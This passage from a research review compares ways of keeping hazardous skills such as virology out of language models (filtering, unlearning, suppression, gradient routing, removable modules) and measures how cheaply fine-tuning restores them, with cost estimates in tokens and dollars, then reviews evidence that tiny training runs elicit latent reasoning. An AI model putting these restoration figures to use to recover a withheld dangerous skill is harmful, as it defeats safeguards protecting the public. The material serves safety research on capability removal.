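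The small advantage of document filtering over unlearning here is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance. The two studies used different unlearning methods, measures of success and filters. Rathi and Radford chose the filtering threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, which left medical tokens in many documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. A claim that document filtering is more durable than unlearning needs to include how strictly the developer filtered.

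Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered protein models on the withheld viral families and measured how much compute each model needed to match the unfiltered one of the same size. The most expensive case, recovering the ability to predict hidden amino acids in the model with 3 billion parameters, took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). On an H100, a common AI chip, running at 34 per cent of its maximum speed and costing $4 an hour, that takes 12 to 20 hours and costs $47 to $79. Recovering the same model's average score for predicting mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23.

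The repaired models were close to the originals, but on a few of the laboratory tests they remained behind by up to 0.14 in correlation. In the models with 650 million parameters, repair also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, more than filtering itself had done. For most purposes that increase would be minor compared with the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that repair closed on the viral proteins most affected by the filter.

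Part of the lost skill came back without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.14 to 0.21, which closed 63 per cent of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a second set of tests, the same fine-tuning closed 33 per cent of the gap. But the unfiltered model also improved with this training, and the filtered model stayed 0.09 behind it. Filtering had evidently left some latent skill that non-viral data could bring out, but that data didn't restore the rest.

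These prices cover compute but not the work of finding and preparing data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They trained only one model for each size and filter, so chance differences between runs could have affected the comparisons. They also stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original version of this model family. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing at that point, so a longer run might have left a larger gap to close.

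### How a 7,000-fold slowdown fits with a cheap repair

Token removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold in a medical model, and repairing a protein model cost $47 to $79. A single model could show both results, because the slowdown comes from comparing two pretraining runs on general text, while a repair starts with a finished model and uses text on one subject.

Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, and the rule they followed, of about 20 training tokens per parameter, gives it some 36 billion tokens of pretraining. Under the same rule, a seven-thousandth of the compute would pay for a tiny unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters and 430 million tokens, and the two would predict medical text about equally badly. (The tiny model falls below the range of sizes they report, 61 million to 1.8 billion, so the exact figure is less reliable than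 its order of magnitude.)

But the two models are equally weak only at medicine. The large one can read well and has learned a good deal of biology and chemistry, so someone who wants to restore its medical skill doesn't have to repeat that training.

Fine-tuning text is also much more concentrated than pretraining text, which suggests a rough upper limit on how much training is needed to restore a skill. If 1 per cent of the original data was medical, training the filtered model on everything the filter removed would take about 1 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, and restoring the skill may not require all of it. In the protein experiments, the filters that removed all viral proteins took out 0.9 or 4.8 per cent of the data, and the largest model recovered fully after training on 0.25 to 0.42 per cent as many tokens as its pretraining used.

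The formula for slowdown magnifies differences as well. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss translates into an enormous ratio of compute. Suppose, to pick a round number, that an unfiltered model's loss on medical text is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is its pretraining compute. Then:

slowdown = (filtered model's loss ÷ unfiltered model's loss)²⁰

With this formula, a loss 19 per cent above the baseline's gives a slowdown of about 30-fold, and a loss 56 per cent above it gives about 7,000-fold. The second gap in loss is three times as large as the first, but the slowdown is more than 200 times as large.

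In Rathi and Radford's results, slowdown ranked the two filters correctly but greatly overstated the difference in how much fine-tuning it would take to undo them. Token removal caused about 230 times the slowdown of document filtering, but the model with token removal needed only about 9 times as many fine-tuning tokens (13 divided by 1.5) as the model with document filtering to reach the baseline's loss.

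How quickly a model seems to recover a skill also depends on how recovery is measured. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, with about a billion parameters, matched its baseline's loss on medical articles after only 0.10 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested with questions, report resistance to about 3,000 times as many tokens. The models and filters also differed, but the tests probably explain part of the gap. A model can lower its loss on articles by picking up their style and common vocabulary, without learning the specific facts it would need to answer questions.

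### Whether larger models are harder to repair

Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed to recover a filtered-out skill, as a share of pretraining, falls as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises. This disagreement matters a great deal for much larger models, which none of these experiments can test directly.

The trends most likely differ because the two studies chose the amount of pretraining differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, from 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest to 36 billion for the largest, a roughly 30-fold increase. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion tokens. This choice can determine whether the number of repair tokens, as a share of pretraining, rises or falls with model size. For example, if the repair takes 10 million tokens for a small model and 100 million for a large one, the share falls from 0.83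 to 0.28 per cent with Rathi and Radford's amounts of pretraining. If both models had trained on 36 billion tokens, it would rise from 0.03 to 0.28 per cent.

This would reconcile the results without proving that it's the whole story. Rathi and Radford worked with text and Maiwald and colleagues with proteins, and the models learned in different ways. The trend in the protein models is also less regular than it sounds. The intervals below show the points between which each filtered model recovered its ability to predict hidden amino acids, with token counts worked out from the training steps:

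| Parameters | Compute for recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 0.13 billion | under 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.13% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The share clearly rises with model size up to 650 million parameters. Beyond that, it might have risen further or fallen slightly. The intervals overlap because Maiwald and colleagues tested the largest model at only four points during fine-tuning. The smallest models were also quick to repair because they had lost very little. Larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but up to 650 million parameters their larger gaps outweighed this.

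For a person who wants to restore a skill, the total cost matters more than the share of pretraining. In the protein models, this cost clearly rises with size, partly because larger models use more compute per token. It grew three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, a four- to fivefold increase in size. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring the skill in a protein model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This is a crude extrapolation from two sizes, and the cost for a language model could be quite different.

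Filtering became more effective as models grew in both studies, but Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. In that case, missed examples that did no harm in a model with 1.8 billion parameters could matter in one a hundred times larger, and the larger model would have less of the skill left to relearn.

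## Suppressing or isolating a skill during pretraining

Instead of discarding the text that a filter removes, a developer can use it during pretraining to suppress or isolate the skill. Suppression uses the text to make the skill harder to learn later, since a little fine-tuning can restore a skill that was only filtered out. Isolation lets the model learn from the text only in parameters that the developer will delete, which mainly helps with the forget-domain text that a filter misses.

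### Training against the withheld subject

DETER, the suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi tested on medicine, starts with a strict filter. They used a classifier to rank educational web pages by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up 20 per cent of all tokens. On test documents, this filter removed 99 per cent of the medical ones, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical.

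Training then combines two kinds of step. Ordinary steps teach the model to predict the filtered text. After every 50 of them, the model takes one suppression step on the most clearly medical pages, those in the top 5 per cent of tokens:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on filtered text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the learning rate, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting the gradient lowers the loss, and adding it raises the loss. The multiplier c sets the strength of suppression, and was 5 in the smaller models and 3 in the largest. Real optimizers also adjust each step using a running record of past gradients. The extra steps add about 2 per cent to pretraining compute.

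The suppression step is plain gradient ascent, which works badly as an unlearning method after pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, the recovery cost rose by only about 6 per cent. Mixing it into pretraining raised the cost more than thirteenfold. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training steps keep supporting useful predictions in other areas while the suppression steps oppose medical ones. They also tried six other suppression losses on a small model, including maximum entropy, and none gave a better balance between recovery cost and general performance.

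Suppression looked far stronger at the end of pretraining when ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimizer's record of past gradients. In a model with 113 million parameters, loss on medical articles rose by 10.99 with a shared record and by 0.47 with separate ones. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and restoring the skill was about equally hard in both cases. The shared record also raised loss on biology abstracts by 25.60, compared with 0.57 for separate records. A developer who tuned the method for the highest medical loss at the end of pretraining would therefore have chosen the shared record, even though it was the worse version.

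### Twenty times more, and still very little

Glarou and Jaggi measured the recovery cost by fine-tuning each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research articles, at the learning rate that matched the baseline's loss fastest. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression ÷ document filtering |
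|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, even though the largest model used a milder setting. But the recovery cost is tiny compared with pretraining. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model's pretraining used about 20.6 billion tokens:

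filtering alone: 0.10 million ÷ 20.6 billion = 0.0005 per cent

filtering with suppression: 2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion = 0.01 per cent

Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so these figures equal two to three steps for filtering alone and about 51 for suppression. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the 2.09 million tokens for suppression take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is about 40 seconds on one H100 chip, or 4 cents, under the assumptions Maiwald and colleagues used for protein models. The estimate excludes the trial runs needed to find a good learning rate.

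Model size doesn't change this much. The largest model tested had nine times as many parameters as the smallest, and needed about five times as many tokens to recover the suppressed skill. If that rate held, a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would need about 70 million tokens, or roughly $150 of compute. This estimate extrapolates from four small models and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the number of tokens needed would have to grow much faster with model size to stop anyone able to fine-tune a model that large.

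### Medical text and medical questions

Predicting medical articles is easier than answering medical questions, so Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on the text of correct exam answers and answers to patients' questions. For the models with 521 million parameters, they took this measurement before fine-tuning and again when the loss on articles first matched the baseline's. The figures show how far each model was behind the baseline:

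| Method | Medical answers, before | Medical answers, after | Biology answers, before | Biology answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 | 0.80 | 1.18 |

Fine-tuning brought the filtered model level with the baseline on articles but did not improve its medical answers. A gap of 1.54 means the model typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the baseline gave it. The suppressed model gave about a tenth. For every method, restoring medical competence would therefore take more tokens than the counts above.

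They may also overstate the advantage of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest models to 16 million tokens and tested them on medical questions, the test closer to medical skill. At the end, the suppressed model was still worse than the model with document filtering alone, but no worse than the one with token filtering, a better filter. Token filtering had caught up with suppression sooner at this model size than at half the size. Nobody has yet combined token filtering with suppression.

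Suppression did less damage to biology than token filtering. In the largest models, before fine-tuning, document filtering alone raised the loss on biology answers by 0.44, suppression by 0.59 and token filtering by 1.01. Compared with document filtering alone, suppression more than tripled the damage to medical answers while only modestly increasing the damage to biology, and it hardly changed the loss on general text. Suppression harmed biology more in smaller models, doubling the damage at 113 million parameters. Starting suppression after 60 per cent of pretraining made the skill harder to restore, but in the 521-million-parameter model it also increased the damage to biology answers from 0.70 to 1.02.

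Suppression also makes the classifier's false positives more harmful, because the model learns to predict badly on harmless pages that the classifier ranks highly. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, and they pretrained each model only once.

### Steering knowledge into parameters that can be deleted

Alex Turner, who co-authored the original work on gradient routing, objects to penalising a skill at all. In his talk *Gradient Routing*, he argues that a penalty can give a model an incentive to keep the skill but not use it where the penalty applies. He proposes letting the model learn the skill while developers control where in the network the learning happens.

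In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter, so knowledge of viruses ends up spread through the same parameters as everything else. *Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and co-authors proposed in 2024, limits which parameters an example can change. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain, lets text from that domain update only that part, and sets the reserved parameters to zero after training.

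Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called *selective gradient masking*, or SGTM. It treats text in three ways:

| Text | Parameters used for prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

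Switching off the reserved parameters for some of the ordinary text trains the model to work without them, so deleting them later does little damage.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved for biology 64 of the 4,096 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After they deleted the reserved parts, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, but better than the strictly filtered model at predicting text on the other three subjects. Its general performance matched that of an unfiltered model trained with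 about 5 per cent less compute.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large core and one small module per subject:

layer output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

The input to the layer is h, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on virology switches on the virology module and always updates it. The text also updates the core some of the time, which lets the core gain from the text but leaks virology knowledge into the core. Roland and colleagues measure the leak with a *compute ratio*, the fraction of the baseline's training run after which the baseline had the same loss as the model. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the baseline. In a test on children's stories, the forget domains were story topics. With a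 topic's module off, the model's ratio on that topic was 0.69 if the topic's text never updated the core and 0.89 if it always did.

They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. With the module for one subject off, the model was about as weak in that subject as one trained on filtered data, and its other abilities stayed close to the baseline's.

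### Why missing labels do less harm

A filter that misses a document leaves it to train the whole model. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from a missed document still ends up in the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, deleted the reserved parameters after training, and calculated:

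leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because every missed token counts as ordinary training text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

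The likely explanation is that labelled Spanish text first builds knowledge of Spanish in the reserved parameters. Those parameters then respond most strongly to any further Spanish, labelled or not, so training on it changes them the most. Gradient measurements fit this explanation. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved parameters proportionally more than the rest of the network, and much more than unlabelled English did.

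Roland and colleagues found a similar effect in a model with 400 million parameters after removing half of the labels from its training data. With its modules off, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the forget domains, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on data filtered with the same labels. On general text, the GRAM model was slightly worse, at 0.96 to 0.99. The researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get this result.

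*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, gives this tolerance of wrong labels as a main reason to prefer routing. The experiments support the claim when labels are missing at random. But a real classifier may miss a whole kind of text, such as lectures. The reserved parameters may respond less to such text if it differs systematically from the labelled examples. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions still to study. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat more realistic, because its labels came from a real classifier and articles on other subjects contained some biology.

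### Restoring a deleted skill

Deleting parameters removes only what they contained, so the remaining network could still hold enough to make relearning fast. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an even mixture of biology and other text until they matched the unfiltered baseline's loss on biology:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
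| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, after deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The withheld skill was as hard to restore in the SGTM model as in the strictly filtered one, and about seven times harder than in the unlearned one. But the SGTM model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss equalled the SGTM model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered the skill at the same rate as the weakly filtered one, so its slightly greater resistance to relearning may come from weaker training overall.

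These token counts are far higher than those for DETER, but the way the researchers fine-tuned and tested the models must explain much of the difference, because RMU needed 13 million tokens here and only 0.15 to 0.17 million in the DETER experiments. The counts therefore don't show that isolation is more durable than suppression. It is safer to compare each method with filtering in the same study. Restoring the skill took 3 to 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering, but no more than about 8 per cent more after SGTM. Isolation seems to make a skill about as hard to restore as good filtering would. Glarou and Jaggi leave a direct comparison with SGTM to future work.

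GRAM gave similar results under a weaker attack. On the children's stories, fine-tuning raised the compute ratio for missing topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With unlearning by maximising entropy, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery. For the realistic subjects, the attacker had about 0.5 million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that more data or compute would partly restore even a filtered model.

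Roland and colleagues also report that larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, recovered less of the missing skill. They acknowledge that part of this trend comes from the test, because the attacker's sample stayed the same size while the training data grew with the model. The sample fell from about 22 per cent of the text on each subject for the smallest model to 0.2 per cent for the largest. The trend is therefore weak evidence that a determined person would find it harder to restore the skill in a larger model.

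*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The method aims to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has into a removable set of experts. New hazardous text updates only these experts, while general text trains the original experts to work without them, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. Parameters shared by all tokens, including the attention layers, stay frozen. Any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after the removable experts are deleted, which makes this approach closer to unlearning a skill than to never learning it.

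### Several models from one training run

Filtering produces only a model without the skill, so a developer who also wants to offer the skill to trusted users has to train another model or add the skill by fine-tuning. One SGTM training run produces both versions, because the network has the skill until deletion removes it. Maiwald and colleagues count this as an advantage over filtering. A company could give the full version to a biosecurity laboratory and the reduced one to everyone else.

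GRAM has four modules that can each be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Roland and colleagues mainly compared five of these profiles (the core alone, and the core with each single module) with separately trained models. They also switched on all four modules together, a setting that never occurred in training, and the model did as well at virology as with the virology module alone.

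A developer can get much of this benefit more simply by pretraining on filtered data and then training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each withheld subject. In the main comparison, adapters matched GRAM on both retention and removal. They did worse when several were active at once, and when half of the labels were missing, they had the same weakness as the filtered model they were added to. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides knowledge much more finely, giving each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own combination of removable neurons. This is useful for deleting one source, but less obviously useful for removing a broad skill learned from many sources.

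For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing the rest of the model. The private modules need protection, because anyone who stole one could attach it to the published core and restore the skill without any training.

Isolation also works less well when two subjects overlap, because the core may need some of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. Training can reduce the overlap somewhat. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) finds that SGTM makes a model represent the forget domain more separately from the rest. Roland and colleagues have not tested how well the separation holds up when a developer trains the model to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. Roland and colleagues also caution that the compute ratio compares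 each model with a baseline of the same size. Their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones, so a skill could become dangerous in a large enough model even as its gap to the baseline widened.

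## Reasoning brought out by very small training runs

In 2025 and 2026, several groups raised ordinary language models' scores on competition mathematics with surprisingly little training. One group used 1,000 worked examples, another used a single problem, and a third changed only 13 parameters. Unlike the password-locked models, these models had not been trained to hide the skill, so the results are the best evidence that a large skill can be latent in a model by accident. However, part of the improvement has little to do with reasoning.

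### A thousand worked examples

The idea goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for that later training. *LIMA* therefore fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers in the style of a helpful assistant. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. But people can prefer an answer for its style, so this was weak evidence about harder skills.

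Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with a long written chain of reasoning. To make the finished model reason for longer, their software added the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The model scored up to 27 per cent higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The added reasoning time raised its score on AIME 2024, an American competition exam with 30 questions, from 50 to 57 per cent, or about two more questions, with no further training.

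*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from this result that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. The comparison with o1-preview can't establish that, because comparing against another company's model doesn't show what the 1,000 examples added. The examples may also have taught the model something new. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), their chains of reasoning came from Google's Gemini, and in a later version from DeepSeek-R1, so the model was copying other systems' reasoning.

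*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that its supporters rely on different kinds of evidence. Some cite the small number of examples needed, as in LIMA and *LIMO* (2025), which applied the "less is more" idea to reasoning. Others cite how few parameters need to change, or what a good prompt can do without training. These measures can give conflicting results. A thousand long solutions may contain a lot of mathematics, so the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much a model already knew.

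### One problem and two million answers

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to separate elicitation from teaching, because the model writes its own solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers against an answer key. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

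The usual training set for this method has thousands of problems, but Wang and colleagues used one. They tested the models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and compared the results with training on 1,209 problems that included the single one:

| Model | Before training | After training on one problem | After training on 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
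| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |

One of the problems they used asks for the speed of the wind, given its pressure on a sail. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had little to learn from it. In 128 attempts before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 per cent of cases, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key gave 12.8. Training on this problem improved the model's scores in every branch of mathematics on the test. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A model can't learn number theory from a problem about sails, so it must have got most of what it needed from somewhere else.

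Training on a single problem can still take a lot of computing. Each training step used 1,024 answers to the problem, and the best result on MATH500 from any single problem came after 1,940 steps, or about two million answers. Most of the improvement came much sooner. With the sail problem, the smaller Qwen model reached 69.8 per cent after 60 steps, or about 61,000 answers, and later reached 74.0. Wang and colleagues say their method saves no computing and may need more than usual. Someone who wanted to restore a skill this way would spend less on finding data but would still have to pay for the training.

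It is also unclear how much of the gain was reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen model put a final answer in the required box on only 60 per cent of MATH500 problems, and about 40 per cent of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it again on the sail problem with a reward for giving any readable final answer, right or wrong. Its score rose from 36.0 to 65.4 per cent. The reward for correct answers brought it to 72.8:

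share of the gain from format = (65.4 − 36.0) ÷ (72.8 − 36.0) = 0.80

On average across six mathematics tests, the share was about two thirds. The rest is harder to attribute to format, since both versions boxed their answers about equally often. The researchers also had another language model look for correct answers outside the box, and it found hardly any, so the untrained model had not reached a correct answer in those cases.

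A prompt alone could produce much of the same gain. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt, the larger Qwen model scored 75.4 per cent with no training, compared with 79.2 after training. The smaller model scored 59.0 with the prompt alone. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat such methods, which need no training. The one-problem training does, but by less than 4 points for the larger model.

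### Thirteen parameters

The number of trained parameters puts a firmer limit on how much a model can have learned. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, kept all the weights of a finished model fixed and added a small adjustment to each weight matrix W:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W has the most effect, and each P is a fixed matrix of random numbers. Training changes only the v's, so each v shifts many weights at once in a direction set in advance. Different layers can share v's, and with enough sharing, 13 of them can adjust the whole network.

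Morris and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way. The average in the table covers six mathematics tests:

| Parameters trained | MATH500 | Average of six tests | Share of the full gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 74.6% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 55.2% | 100% |

The scores in the first and last rows come from another study, so differences in testing could account for some of the gap between the rows. The better-known result, also with 13 parameters, is 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. It is hard to interpret because Morris and colleagues give two scores for the untrained model. One is 76 per cent, which would make the gain 15 points, and the other is 88.2 per cent, which would make it about 3. The MATH500 results are therefore better evidence.

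At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, about as much as four or five words of text. The fixed matrices add no mathematical knowledge, since they are either random or taken from the model's own weights. The model therefore can't have learned much mathematics from this training. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Donoway and colleagues recovered a smaller share of the possible improvement with updates of a similar size.

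Supervised fine-tuning did worse with such small updates. With 13 parameters it reached 83 per cent on GSM8K, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and supervised training makes the model learn them all. A reward carries at most one bit per answer, but that bit is only about whether the answer was right. Someone with good demonstrations and plenty of trainable parameters wouldn't face this limit.

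Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. If this trend continues, bringing out a latent skill would take a smaller change in a larger model, though not necessarily less computing. The evidence for the trend comes from one model family and only from mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

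### Whether reinforcement learning adds skill

A model's average score can rise because it has gained a skill or because it uses an existing one more reliably. To distinguish these, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average over the two problems is:

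| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

Training seems to have made the model eight times better when it gets one attempt, but the untrained model solves more problems when both get 100 attempts. Training made one solution more common, but the trained model no longer finds the other.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved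 about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. It also assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning easier to reach but does not add to it. Distillation from a stronger model, however, let models solve problems that they could not solve before. Because s1 was trained on another model's reasoning, it is weaker evidence for a latent skill than the reinforcement learning experiments are.

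Other researchers disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a chosen order, called a curriculum, can enable a model to do things it could not do before. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position and attributes the improvement to a few decisions that the original model would not make.

Combining old skills could produce something new. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the untrained model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so even at k = 1,000 its score is only about 1 per cent. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it solves the five-step problem at the first attempt about 59 per cent of the time. Training has made the whole solution practical by improving steps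 the model could already sometimes do. The image generators that Park and colleagues studied similarly combined familiar properties when they drew small blue circles.

Whether the five-step solution was latent depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they chose values of k that fit a realistic budget. Their results are good evidence that the training methods they tested mostly sharpened existing skills on these problems. The results don't rule out that longer training or a better sequence of problems could build new skills, and the researchers call for more work on this.

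Evidence about how the model's reasoning changes is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), however, training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset raised accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent and improved two measures of the quality of the written reasoning. A better habit of writing out steps could explain that improvement, so it doesn't settle whether the model gained an ability.

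For someone trying to restore a withheld skill, whether training sharpens an existing skill or adds a new one may matter less than whether they can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run a thousand attempts through a set of tests and keep the one that passes. But if each test takes a week in a laboratory, a skill that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use, and training that makes it work every time adds something important, even if the model technically had the skill before.

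### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If a model already has a skill, the reward might not need to teach it much. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by making the reward progressively worse. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, the same test as MATH500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
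| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

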